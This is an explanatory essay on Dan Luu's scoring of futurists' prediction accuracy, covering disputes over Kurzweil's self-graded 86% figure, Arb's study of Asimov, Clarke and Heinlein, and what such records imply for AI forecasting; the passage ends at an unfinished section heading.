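# Dan Luu's "Futurist prediction methods and accuracy" and what it means for AI forecasting

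## What the essay tested and what it found

"Futurist prediction methods and accuracy" is an essay of about 30,000 words that the programmer and blogger Dan Luu published on 12 September 2022. Luu checked what eight well-known futurists, people who predict how technology and society will change over decades, had said would happen by the time he wrote, and marked their predictions right or wrong. Only three had made enough clear, dated predictions to be scored, and the best of the three was right about one time in ten. He then looked at a few people he remembered as good predictors to see what they had done differently.

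Luu is an engineer rather than a forecaster. He joined Google in 2013 and writes mostly about hardware, software and how technology companies make decisions. Luu notes in *About danluu.com* that his blog gets millions of hits a month.

Luu was interested in the futurists mainly as test cases. He had been reading people who try to work out what problems humanity will face 10 to 50 years from now, so that they can choose work that will matter then. The ones he discusses in an appendix are longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is among the most important things anyone can do today. Their forecasts there are about AI timelines, or when AI will reach some stated level. Few people who predict this far ahead have a track record, because most of the dates they name are still to come. Luu therefore set out to learn which methods had worked for people whose dates had passed, and then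 see who uses those methods now.

### How he graded

Luu started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists so that he wouldn't choose people based on his own opinion of them. He left out six, including Stephen Hawking, whose predictions were too far in the future to grade, and the musician Laurie Anderson, for whom he found only song lyrics that allegedly predicted the September 11 attacks. For most of the other eight, he read a major book from the beginning, often stopping once the author seemed to be repeating himself, and noted what the author expected and by when.

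Luu scored predictions as written, counting one as right only if every part of it came true by its stated date. For example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Only the book-sized computers existed, so Luu marked the whole prediction wrong. Near misses, such as a prediction that came true five years late, also counted as wrong.

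Luu did not grade every statement. He excluded claims that something "may" happen, because they are true whether or not it happens. He also excluded statements that were already true when the author wrote them, and ones that could hardly fail, like the forecast that big institutions would go on winning and losing fortunes in volatile markets.

Luu was lenient in giving credit for a correct outcome even when the author's reason was wrong. For example, Patrick Dixon predicted in *Futurewise* (1998) that software would always have bugs, and so far it has. He reasoned that programmers would always be rewriting their code for the next generation of chips, but that rewriting causes hardly any bugs.

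Luu's scoring was somewhat inconsistent. He didn't score Dixon's forecast that television networks would lose prime-time viewers, calling it boring and already happening. He said the same of Dixon's forecast that share trading would move to cheap online brokers, but scored it as correct. A choice like this changes Dixon's result by about one percentage point.

### The futurists' results

Dixon had the best record, with 8 of 79 predictions correct, or 10%. That count covers only the introduction and first chapter of *Futurewise*, but Luu skimmed the rest and thought its hit rate was no better. Dixon was right that mobile phones would take over from landlines and that digital cameras would replace 35mm film. He was wrong that a scanner in the rubbish bin would reorder a household's food by 2000. The count looks slightly low, since Luu's appendix marks at least ten of Dixon's predictions "yes",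 including one whose text Luu had lost. Ten of 79 would be 13%.

Kurzweil scored 4 of 59, or 7%, on a list of predictions that an associate had cited as 86% correct. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on the part of *Visions* (1997) that Luu read. Luu gives no count for Kaku, but says the score would be 6% if one half-credited prediction got full credit, which implies about 17 predictions. One more correct prediction would have tripled Kaku's score. The percentages therefore can't be used to rank the forecasters, though all of them are low.

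The other five got no comparable score. Alvin Toffler opens *Future Shock* (1970) by asking readers to imagine "probably" in front of every "will", and most of his predictions are implied rather than stated. Luu thinks he tended to call trends unstoppable just before they stopped, such as the rise in travel speed from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 18,000 in orbit. John Naisbitt's *Megatrends*, based on how much space local newspapers gave each topic, is decent on the general direction of change, but its predictions are too vague to check. Jacque Fresco's *Looking Forward* (1969) mostly describes "the twenty-first century" as a whole, most of which is still to come. For Buckminster Fuller, Luu found only an interview with a handful of predictions, including that we would send people by radio. Gerard O'Neill wrote mainly about the year 2081, but he also expected satellites to beam power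 to Earth by 2000 and many space colonies to exist by about 2010.

Luu found no correct predictions among those by Fresco, Fuller and O'Neill whose dates had passed, but there were too few to compare their 0% accuracy with Dixon's 10%.

### The people who did better

With every futurist on the list doing badly, Luu had no successes to learn from, so he added some from memory.

Steve Yegge is a programmer who worked at Amazon and Google. In 2004 he made ten predictions, nine of them gradable, mostly about the next five to ten years. Luu scores them 4.5 out of 9 as written, or 7 or 8 out of 9 if getting the general direction right is enough. Yegge predicted that whoever built a single place for people to socialise, create things and compete lightly with each other would become very rich. Facebook started that year. His clearest failure was expecting programming languages descended from Lisp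 to take over. When Luu first reviewed the predictions, in 2015, he attributed most of the misses to Yegge underestimating how much inertia would slow changes that were coming.

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, makes public bets, and had won all 23 that had come due. Luck is a poor explanation for this record. When he had won 20, a post at Econlib pointed out that the odds against calling 20 coin tosses in a row are more than a million to one. Unlike someone calling coin tosses, though, Caplan chooses his bets. In *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, the statistician Andrew Gelman attributes the record to good judgment about which bets to accept, because people bring Caplan strong, unrealistic opinions and he turns them into wagers. A commenter there added that nobody knows how many bets he has turned down. Caplan has also been lucky at least once, when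 he bet in 2008 that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left on 31 January 2020.

Luu thought that betting this way could never pick out a big change until it was already very likely. Caplan's later bet on AI supports Luu's view. Caplan's reference class, the set of past cases with which he compared AI, was new technology in general, and he thought at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. So he bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, that AI would still be failing his economics exams years later. Under the terms Barnett gives in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Caplan loses if an AI gets an A- or better on at least five of his six latest midterms by 30 January 2029.

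ChatGPT had just earned a D on one of these exams. Three months later, both men gave GPT-4 an A on the same exam. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that "Base rates have clearly failed me," and put his remaining chance of winning the bet at 10 to 15%. The bet runs to 2029, so the result did not affect his record, and Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024) still reported that he had never lost a bet.

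Luu's last example is a set of Microsoft memos from the 1990s, which became public through the legal case against the company. They include Nathan Myhrvold's "Road Kill on the Information Highway" (1993) and Bill Gates's "The Internet Tidal Wave" (1995). The memos rarely give dates for their predictions, so Luu judged only their general picture of the future. He thought it was about as accurate as Yegge's predictions on the generous reading, and much more ambitious. For example, the executives foresaw that the web browser could become a platform for other programs, as Windows was, and that this could cost Microsoft control of the internet, but they still failed to prevent it.

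According to Luu, Yegge and the Microsoft executives all had detailed knowledge of their field. Dixon, by contrast, made a mistake that someone who knew how a phone network works would have caught in a minute or two. He expected the price of phone calls to fall so far that companies would stop keeping records of individual calls, because the records would cost more than the calls. He was roughly right about the price. But noting who called whom takes far less data than carrying the conversation, and people make only so many calls in a day, so the records were always going to be cheap.

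They also made a habit of reviewing their own mistakes. Yegge gave his own predictions a lower score than Luu did, and Microsoft's executives blamed themselves in writing for not foreseeing that poor backward compatibility would make the OS/2 operating system fail. Futurists, by contrast, tend to count only their correct predictions. One who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% of them right still has 20 successes to advertise.

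Luu gives a list of the errors he kept meeting:

- not learning from past mistakes
- knowing a subject only well enough to talk about it at a party
- applying one or two big ideas, such as Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) or quantum mechanics, to every question
- being too certain, above all that exponential growth will carry on
- "panacea thinking", where computers or nanotechnology will solve any problem one can name
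- seeing only the good side of a new technology, or only the bad side
- starting from an assumption with no evidence behind it, as Fresco did when he worked out the future from the values people would hold and took those values to be his own

Luu also looked briefly at pessimists and found that they did no better. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. When that did not happen, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

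### Whether the comparison is fair

The two groups differ in more than how they made their predictions.

| Predictor | How Luu chose them | How far ahead | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon | Wikipedia's list | mostly 2 to 20 years | as written | 8 of 79 (10%) |
| Kurzweil | Wikipedia's list | mostly 10 to 20 years | as written | 4 of 59 (7%) |
| Kaku | Wikipedia's list | mostly about 20 years | as written | 3%, no count given |
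| Yegge | from memory | mostly 5 to 10 years | as written / generous | 4.5 of 9 / 7 to 8 of 9 |
| Caplan | from memory | set by each bet | terms of each bet | 23 of 23 |
| Microsoft executives | from memory | mostly undated | general vision | no count |

The most serious problem, in the second column, is that Luu picked the accurate group because he already knew they had been accurate. Anything they have in common will therefore look like the cause of their success. To test whether deep knowledge leads to good predictions, one would have to start with people who have that knowledge, whether or not their predictions came true, and count how many were right. Luu did not do this, though he acknowledges the bias.

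Luu's own examples suggest that such a count would find many failures. Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft after Gates, said there was "no chance" of the iPhone winning significant market share, even though, as Luu points out, his information was as good as what Microsoft's leaders had a decade earlier. Luu also says that the leaders of Novell, IBM and Sun, who also knew computing well, had a worse idea of where it was going than Microsoft's leaders did. Knowledge of the field may well be necessary, but the essay doesn't show how often it is enough.

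In response to the objection about survivorship bias, Luu says that Yegge remained accurate after Luu first noticed him. He adds that Yegge and the Microsoft executives were often right for the reasons they gave, which is harder to do by luck than simply being right. These are fair points, but some of the evidence on Yegge is in internal Google posts that outsiders cannot read, and Luu says he has not examined Caplan's reasoning.

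Yegge also has a score under the strict standard, so the looser one matters less. He scored 50%, far above anyone on the Wikipedia list. But that score rests on nine predictions, mostly of moderate changes, while the futurists tended to predict revolutionary ones.

Luu says that the futurists' near-term predictions were not close to 50% accurate either. Dixon's list supports him. In 1998, Dixon expected mobile phones to be free by 2000 and most households in rich countries to have several phone numbers by 2005. So looking far ahead cannot alone explain why the futurists failed. There is almost no evidence on whether the good predictors would have done well at long range. Luu set out to judge people who look 10 to 50 years ahead, but his good predictors were mostly tested over a decade or less.

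Luu also did all the grading himself. A reader who goes by ESRogs found an error in the essay that Luu considered fairly major, although it affected only an example. In a later piece, *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu admits that he finds it hard not to get sloppy after reading a long run of bad predictions, and that this happened with the futurists. He thinks a team of independent graders would do better, but doubts that anyone would take the trouble. The scores are so low that a few grading errors would not change the overall finding.

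### Tetlock, and the sequel

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent much of his career measuring forecasters' accuracy, and *Superforecasting* is his popular account of the results. Luu says he read it, and other people's evaluations, only after he had finished grading and written 98% of the essay. He mostly agreed with it. In Tetlock's data, too, people who explain everything with one or two big ideas do badly, and people who dig into the particulars of a question do better. Since the two men studied very different predictors, their agreement is some evidence for Luu's conclusions, and it probably supports the one about detailed knowledge better than his hand-picked examples do.

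The forecasters Tetlock studied mostly worked outside their own fields, and they answered narrow questions by studying the data and thinking in probabilities. The forecasters Luu judged successful had spent years in one industry and were predicting its general direction.

Tetlock and Luu disagree about how far ahead anyone can predict. Tetlock writes that in his earlier research the accuracy of experts "declined toward chance five years out", and that there is no evidence of anyone predicting political or economic events ten years ahead, apart from the very obvious and the occasional lucky hit. Luu thinks some of the predictors he studied were accurate further ahead than that, because they knew their fields better and because it is easier to say whether a trend will continue than to foresee an event like the Arab Spring, which depended on a string of coincidences. Someone in 1980 could reasonably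 have guessed that computers would go on getting smaller and faster. That seems right, but examples like this suggest only that an expert can sometimes tell where a technology is heading. They are much weaker evidence that anyone can predict when it will arrive.

Luu meant the essay to be the first half of a project and planned a second post evaluating people who make long-range predictions today. His index of his writing listed no such post by July 2026. The closest is his 2026 piece on Ed Zitron, a widely cited AI sceptic, which he does not present as the sequel. Luu had ChatGPT list Zitron's predictions, checked them against the original posts and found them generally wrong. For example, Zitron had said that someone at Google should lose their job for forecasting 500 million users for its Gemini model, which went on to reach 750 million. Luu rates Zitron's reasoning as about average for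 the futurists, and closest to Kurzweil's in its use of numbers to look rigorous.

But Zitron is one person, his predictions are mostly short-range, and he isn't a longtermist. The 2022 appendix is all Luu has published on the forecasters who prompted the project.

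## Ray Kurzweil's predictions: 86% or 7% correct?

The 86% is Kurzweil's own figure. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct" (he expected them to come true within a year or two), 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups total 127 out of 147, or 86%. He was still quoting that figure in an interview with Fortune (2017).

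Luu graded a different set of predictions from those 147. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had repeated the 86% figure in an article that cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, and Luu graded that list as it stood when the article came out. He counted 4 of 59 predictions as correct. Adding three doubtful items, and counting all three as correct, raises the result to 7 of 62, or 11%.

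The Wikipedia list covers a much longer period than Kurzweil's essay. It begins with a voice-activated typewriter due in 1985, and about forty of its items are for 2019, compared with fifteen for 2009. So the two percentages describe different sets of predictions, and most of the predictions in Luu's set were for twenty years ahead rather than ten. The two men also used very different standards for counting a prediction as correct.

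### How the two men graded

Some predictions appear in both sets in similar words, which makes it possible to compare the standards directly.

| Prediction for the 2000s | Kurzweil's verdict | Luu's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cables are disappearing | Correct: he had not written that they would be gone | No: even in 2022 they were nowhere near disappearing |
| People use computer displays built into eyeglasses | Correct: some army units and Japanese consumers had them | No: pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999 |
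| Telephones translate between speakers of different languages | Essentially correct: phone apps appeared in late 2009 | No: the technology was basically hopeless in 2010 |

Kurzweil also marked his prediction of ring-sized computers essentially correct, though Luu marked it wrong. Kurzweil's reasoning was partly that an iPod nano is not much larger than a credit card.

In each case Kurzweil counts a prediction as right if something of the kind exists. He points out that he never said eyeglass displays would be common. But if a few specialised users are enough, the prediction was already true when he made it. John Rennie, in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), raises the same objection to a talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. Taken literally, that was false. If Kurzweil meant only that phones and other small devices would take over some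 of a computer's work, he was predicting almost nothing, since much of his audience in 2005 may already have carried such a device.

Some predictions are worded too clearly to be read loosely. Kurzweil predicted that people would create most text by dictating to a computer. He concedes this had not happened by 2009, but still marks the prediction partially correct because a dictation app became popular that December.

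Luu's standard, by contrast, can be harsh. One prediction on his list is that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use by 2019. Neural networks were widely used by then, but genetic algorithms, which search for a solution by repeatedly mutating and selecting candidates, were not. Luu marked the whole prediction wrong, pointing to the "and".

Kurzweil avoids this problem by splitting his sentences into parts and grading each part separately. He counts one sentence about telephones as two correct predictions, that calls are mainly wireless and that they routinely include high-resolution video. He marks the second correct even though, as he notes, most American carriers did not yet offer video calls on mobile phones.

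There is no natural way to divide a book into separate predictions. According to IEEE Spectrum, Kurzweil said in early 2010 that the same book contained 108 predictions for 2009, of which 102, or 94%, were correct or essentially correct. By October he counted 147 predictions and put his accuracy at 86%.

### What outside graders found

Ratings by people other than Kurzweil and Luu are better evidence on the 2009 predictions. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong divided the book's forecasts for that year into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Of their ratings, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A second group, from a volunteering site called Youtopia, was harsher, with 30% of ratings true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was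 an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself.

Luu objects that the data are thin. The first group produced 506 ratings, about as many as three people would produce if they rated every prediction. Only one person rated them all, and nobody else rated more than 68%. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but both groups put Kurzweil's accuracy at half his own figure or less.

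The grading standard matters as much here as it did between Kurzweil and Luu. Armstrong had first graded ten randomly chosen predictions himself and found five at least partly true. A reader on LessWrong, the forum where he published, thought Kurzweil deserved 10 to 20% rather than 50%. The reader required every part of a prediction to be basically right, while Armstrong gave a "weakly true" if most of it was. The reader's estimate, which was for 2009 alone, is close to Luu's range.

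In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. 34 volunteers rated 105 statements, and the results were worse. Half of the votes were "false", another 15% were "weakly false", and only 12% were "true". Luu's list has a large share of 2019 predictions, which probably lowered Kurzweil's score and would have done so whatever standard Luu used.

Holden Karnofsky, who used Armstrong's figures to defend the record of futurists, took the 12% to mean that 12% of the predictions were true. Luu pointed out that it is a share of votes, and that counting by prediction gives other answers. With "true" scored as 1 and "false" as 5, the possibilities are:

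| What makes a prediction "true" | Number out of 105 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating under 1.5 | 3 | 3% |
| Median rating is "true" | 6 | 6% |
| Mean rating under 2 | 8 | 8% |
| "True" is the commonest rating | 14 | 13% |

Pooling all the votes can distort the measured accuracy when raters can skip questions. Suppose ten people are asked about two predictions, one plainly true and one false. If they all rate both, half the votes are "true". If eight of them skip the false one, 10 of the 12 votes (83%) are "true", although only one of the two predictions came true.

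In Armstrong's 2020 data, though, skipping made little difference. Of the 34 volunteers, 24 rated everything, and most of the others stopped partway through a randomly ordered list. Without the four who had skipped around, the totals were the same to two significant figures. The more serious problem is that pooled votes can't show how many predictions the raters agreed on. A total of 12% could mean that everyone accepted the same 12% of the predictions, or that about four of the 34 raters accepted every prediction and the rest accepted none.

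Luu preferred the strictest count in the table, which gives 3%. A reply on LessWrong objected that requiring a mean under 1.5 lets a few outliers decide the result. The arithmetic supports this objection, since a prediction that 29 of 34 raters vote "true" and five vote "false" has a mean of 1.59 and fails. Those five may have misread the prediction or got their facts wrong. On a prediction about cochlear implants, for example, "true" was the most common vote, but the mean was about 2.5, apparently because people disagreed about what "widely used" meant.

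The reply also rejected Luu's view that any prediction rated less than "true" is false when read as written. It argued that a vote of "weakly true" records a grader's opinion, often about a vague sentence, and that a fifty-year forecast that comes true a year late is a different kind of error from a five-year forecast that still hasn't come true after fifty years. Both points seem right. But when the person who wrote the reply checked the 14 predictions for which "true" was the most common vote, they accepted eight as true. That is 8% of the 105 predictions, almost the same as Luu's score on the Wikipedia list.

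The outside graders scored Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 at between 30% and 42% if partly true predictions count, and much lower if they don't. For his 2019 predictions, a strict score of around 10% looks about right. Only Kurzweil and people quoting him give a figure near 86%.

### Why the curves misled him

Luu blames most of the misses on trend extrapolation, or assuming that a measured rate of change will continue. Kurzweil calls his version the law of accelerating returns. He argues that measures of information technology, such as how much computation a dollar buys, grow exponentially, and that the growth rate itself keeps rising, which makes the growth "double exponential". When one technology reaches its limits, he says, another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

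In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil applied this well beyond computers. He argued that the economy was also on a double exponential path, so future recessions were likely to be "shallow and short lived", but the worst recession since the 1930s began six years later.

His forecast for life expectancy, in the same essay, shows most clearly what can go wrong. He wrote that the human lifespan was growing by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be growing by more than a year every year. After that, people's remaining life expectancy would grow faster than they used it up, so there would be no limit to how long they could expect to live.

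Luu compared the starting figure with the statistics. Life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States, and by 0.1 among the groups that already lived longest. It was rising by 0.3 worldwide, but mostly because poorer populations were catching up as fewer people died early, which is little help in predicting how long the longest-lived will live. Kurzweil had taken the most favourable number and rounded it up to nearly 0.5. He also hadn't plotted the series, although he recommends plotting other trends. Since 1950 the series has been roughly a straight line, bending slightly downwards.

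By 2016 Kurzweil was giving 2029 as the date for unlimited life expectancy. In 15 years, the date had moved back by 18.

Computers really did improve exponentially, but Kurzweil still got their future wrong. According to Luu, he plotted the progress of silicon chips along with one point from long before silicon, when progress had followed a different curve. He then fitted what looks like a cubic. The old point pulled the early part of the curve down, so the later part bent upwards, and Kurzweil read the bend as double exponential growth.

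It helped that chip companies were briefly beating their industry's official roadmap at the time, but engineers did not expect that to last. Smaller transistors had made processors faster partly because each one used less power, so a chip could run faster without overheating. Engineers knew that this effect, called Dennard scaling, was about to end and that the wires between transistors were becoming a bottleneck. Luu recalls that undergraduate classes covered all this while Kurzweil was predicting faster growth than ever.

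Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 a computer costing $4,000 in 1999 dollars would perform 20 quadrillion calculations per second, his estimate for the human brain. Luu declined to grade this prediction because raw calculations per second are a poor measure of what a computer can do. A blog post, *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), compared it with an Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and performed about 11 trillion calculations per second, less than a thousandth of Kurzweil's figure.

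Patrick Dixon made a different kind of mistake about phone lines. He was roughly right that they would keep getting cheaper, but he concluded from this that homes would have many of them by 2005. He also expected mobile phones and digital technology to spread even faster than they did, which would have left households with little use for extra lines. He didn't consider how his other predictions would affect demand for phone lines.

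In each of these examples, the forecaster could have found the problem at the time from published statistics, a conversation with a chip engineer, or another chapter of his own book. Extrapolating a trend isn't always a mistake, but these examples show the risk of doing it without knowing what has been driving the trend. Anyone judging a forecast based on the growth of AI computation should likewise ask what has been driving that growth.

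### Bold predictions that come true late

Kurzweil's best defence is that being a few years out hardly matters when everyone else is out by decades. He has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer will pass the Turing test, by convincing judges that it is human, by 2029. Kurzweil asks what we should think if one first passes in 2033. Kapor would win the bet, but Kurzweil would have been much closer to the truth than people who thought it would take centuries.

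Kurzweil can cite real cases in his defense, such as his forecast of a 20-petaflop supercomputer by 2009. A critic called it "wildly, laughably wrong", but IBM was already building one that was due to start running in 2012.

Several of Kurzweil's AI predictions have also come true after their deadlines. In his 2001 essay, he expected computers to read and understand documents on their own by the second decade of the century, and then to read all the world's literature. GPT-4, which learned from a huge amount of text and got an A on Caplan's exam in 2023, is a fair match, about three years late. He also expected computers to be making their own art and music in every field by 2019. Luu thought this had not come close to happening by then, even in spirit, but image generators became popular in 2022, and programs that generate whole songs followed within about two years.

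Kurzweil expected driverless cars on highways by 2009, and told Fortune he had got this wrong. For 2019, he predicted that computers would do most of the driving and that the law would forbid people to drive on highways unassisted. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in some cities, but in 2026 people still do nearly all the driving, and no such ban exists.

The delays range from about three years to more than seventeen, which limits how useful the predictions were. Someone who knew in 1999 that Kurzweil's predictions tended to be early could not have corrected them by adding ten years to each or doubling the time allowed. A prediction that comes true late also may not support the reasoning behind it. For example, Kurzweil expected most teaching and meetings to be remote by 2019, and the pandemic made them remote for a while in 2020.

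Luu accepts that bold predictions can be valuable even if they are all off by ten years, but he argues that Kurzweil's correct predictions weren't the bold ones. They included continued economic growth without a global collapse, better machine translation than in 1999, and wide use of cochlear implants, which had been spreading slowly and steadily for years. None of these depended on accelerating returns. If two people make the same 40 safe predictions and get the same 7 right, and one of them adds 22 wild predictions that all fail, Luu sees no reason to credit that person for boldness.

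This is a good answer to anyone who cites Kurzweil's overall hit rate as evidence for his method. But it depends partly on Luu's scoring, because he marked some predictions wrong for one reason even though they contained bold claims that came true. The wide use of neural networks is the obvious example. In the discussion below *Assessing Kurzweil*, a reader argued in 2020 that people in 1999 would have dismissed that idea. The same reader thought Kurzweil had been too optimistic about hardware and biology but much better on software, including speech recognition and translation, where nothing about the methods of 1999 suggested how good the software would become.

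Privacy is another example. Armstrong's volunteers gave their second-best rating to the prediction that people would protect themselves with near-unbreakable encryption and that privacy would still be a major political issue. Armstrong thought this was far from obvious in 1999. Luu's list puts a similar claim in the same item as a prediction that cameras would watch all public places and workplaces, and Luu marks the whole item wrong.

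Marking each part separately would give Kurzweil credit for these, but it would also count predictions that no one could get wrong. Armstrong's list included the forecast that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel by 2009, followed by the forecast that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, which gave Kurzweil 50% on the two predictions.

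## Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein: the dispute with Holden Karnofsky

Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* relies mainly on a study of three science fiction writers and puts Armstrong's ratings of Kurzweil in an appendix. Karnofsky commissioned the study in 2022, while he was co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in human history, and people often responded that humans have always been bad at predicting the long-run future. The economist Tyler Cowen had asked how good past thinkers were at it, and warned against looking only at those who became famous by getting something big right.

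Karnofsky therefore wanted people who had predicted things somewhat like advances in AI, who had probably given them some thought, and whose fame didn't depend on having been right. He vaguely remembered hearing of the "Big Three" of science fiction, searched for the phrase, and got Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. This is a sensible way to avoid choosing people because their predictions came true. Some selection bias may remain, because readers may forget science fiction writers whose futures come to look ridiculous, and Asimov was a well-known commentator on the future as well as a novelist.

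### How Arb Research scored them

The consultancy Arb Research collected 475 files of the writers' books, essays and interviews, about a third of their nonfiction, and ignored their fiction. Over about eight weeks, Arb's researchers pulled out every prediction they could find with some bearing on technology, and worked with contractors to grade each one as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. Karnofsky counted only predictions about events at least 30 years ahead, which was nearly all of them.

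The graders also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5. A 1 was already generally known when the author wrote it, a 2 was the expert consensus, and a 3 was speculative but in line with a trend. A 4 went beyond the trend or was oddly detailed, and a 5 was "prescient", with no trend to base it on.

Arb offered $5 for each spreadsheet cell it changed after a reader's correction. One reader objected that Arb had marked Heinlein right for predicting in 1949 that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft through a continent-wide radar net. Arb changed the grade to ambiguous, but the reader thought the prediction was plainly wrong. The reader also thought Heinlein deserved credit for saying that space travel would come much sooner than in fifty years, since Sputnik flew eight years later. Arb kept its grade of "wrong", reasoning that Heinlein must have meant travel for ordinary people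 because he was writing about a family with an aunt living on the Moon.

The table gives the counts and two ways of turning them into a score. Karnofsky leaves out the middle grade.

| Writer | Right | Ambiguous or near miss | Wrong | Score without middle grade | Score if middle grade is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 14 | 29 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 48 | 148 | 47% | 40% |
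| Heinlein | 19 | 7 | 41 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. In 1964, Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a crewed expedition would be in preparation. He also predicted that by then people would use their phone screens to study documents and photographs, and that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground.

Clarke had a similar hit rate, but many of his correct predictions amount to saying that progress won't be very exciting. In 1950, for example, he thought the first craft to explore the planets would stay in orbit and might well have no crew. He was also sometimes far too bold. In 1949, he expected robot explorers to be all over Mars by 1983.

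Heinlein did badly. Arb could clearly grade 17 of his difficult predictions, and one was right. He was right that there would be no time travel, but that was easy to predict. He predicted in one place that we would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that we would have conquered it.

Karnofsky concluded that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were "mediocre" as a group but not hopeless. *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance* (Leech, 2022), the report on the study, gave much the same verdict: "They weren't great, but weren't terrible either."

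### Luu's objections to the scores

Luu agrees that truly ambiguous predictions should be left out, but he counts a near miss as a miss. For Asimov, Karnofsky's rule gives 23 right out of 52, or 44%. Counting all 14 predictions in the middle grade as misses gives 23 out of 66, or 35%. Luu's rule would give a figure in between, because Arb's middle grade includes both ambiguous predictions and near misses.

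The choice matters more for Asimov's predictions about what technology would be able to do, which Karnofsky considers the most relevant to AI. Eleven were right, four were wrong and eight were in between. Asimov scores 73% if those eight are excluded and 48% if they are included.

Karnofsky's rule is defensible because, on the full sets, it gives nearly the same scores as half credit for each prediction in the middle grade, which is a fair way to treat someone who was almost right. But *Futurism's Track Record*, an earlier LessWrong post, suggested that futurists are much better at judging what will be technically possible than when. If so, leaving out near misses removes many of their timing errors, which are the errors that matter to anyone interested in AI timelines.

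Luu also thought that Arb had given credit for statements that weren't predictions. One "unambiguously right" item was a series of questions about what computers might do to professional sport. Another was the statement that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well be" used to the full. A third was that the consequences of pollution would become more apparent and people would try harder to deal with them, which only extends a trend already under way.

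A reader in the discussion below *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions* thought it odd that Luu criticises futurists for being too certain but refuses to grade "may" statements. On reflection, the reader sided with Luu. A bare "may" can't be marked right or wrong, as a confident prediction can, and a set of them can't be checked against how often the events happened, as stated probabilities can.

Luu's broadest objection is that Karnofsky used the scores to support precise forecasts of his own without first saying that they were weak evidence for such forecasts. Arb itself noted that the predictions were usually very vague, and that almost none gave a year by which some technology would pass a measurable threshold. A vague prediction has more ways to come true, so a 45% hit rate on such predictions doesn't show much about how often precise ones will succeed.

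Even so, Luu accepted that the three writers did significantly better than the futurists he had graded himself. To bring Asimov down to Dixon's 10%, someone would have to mark about 16 of Asimov's 23 correct predictions wrong. But the gap doesn't show that the novelists were better forecasters, because most of their predictions had no dates. Kurzweil and Dixon usually gave dates, and Luu marked their predictions wrong for being late.

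Luu gave examples of grades he disagreed with but did not regrade the whole set, which would be slow work. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer, who works at the forecasting organisation Sage, tested in 2025 whether a language model could do the regrading cheaply. He gave OpenAI's models a newspaper article by Asimov and asked them to find the predictions and grade them on Arb's scale. In the run he reports, the model found 15 predictions where Arb had found 14. Ten matched, and seven of those got the same grade.

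Seven out of ten is consistent with a true rate of agreement from about 35% to 93%. The figure is also probably too high, because Spicer had adjusted his instructions several times to bring the model's grades closer to Arb's. Before that, the model had generally graded more harshly than Arb, as Luu did, though a single article is weak evidence of a pattern. The number of predictions also varied between runs, from 12 to 17 with the steadier of the two models he tried. Newer models would no doubt be more consistent, but someone would still have to specify whether a near miss counts as a miss.

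### How hard were the predictions?

Even a score that everyone accepted would be hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. Anyone can be right most of the time by making easy predictions, such as that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. For this reason, Karnofsky says he can't tell what to make of two other studies he cites, which found overall accuracy of 76% and 37% for long-range forecasts. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, had already searched for such studies for Open Philanthropy and found that he could learn little from any of them.

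These studies need a baseline to compare forecasters against, such as a poll of educated people who answered the same questions at the same time, or a straight line drawn through the past data. Muehlhauser found that such comparisons are rarely possible for old forecasts, because nobody ran the poll and the data often don't exist.

Arb's difficulty scale is a substitute for a baseline, and it doesn't seem to work very well. Harder predictions should come true less often, but Asimov was right on 48% of the 21 predictions that Arb rated 4 or 5, compared with 44% overall, and Clarke was right on 58% of 24, compared with 47% overall. With so few predictions, the difference may be luck. But the graders knew how things had turned out, and this may have affected their ratings, especially as they called a 5 "prescient", a word people use for predictions that came true.

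The ratings also fit poorly with Karnofsky's remark that Clarke's predictions "tend to be pretty nonobvious", because only 28 of the 325 got a 4 or 5.

### Should past failures count against AI forecasts?

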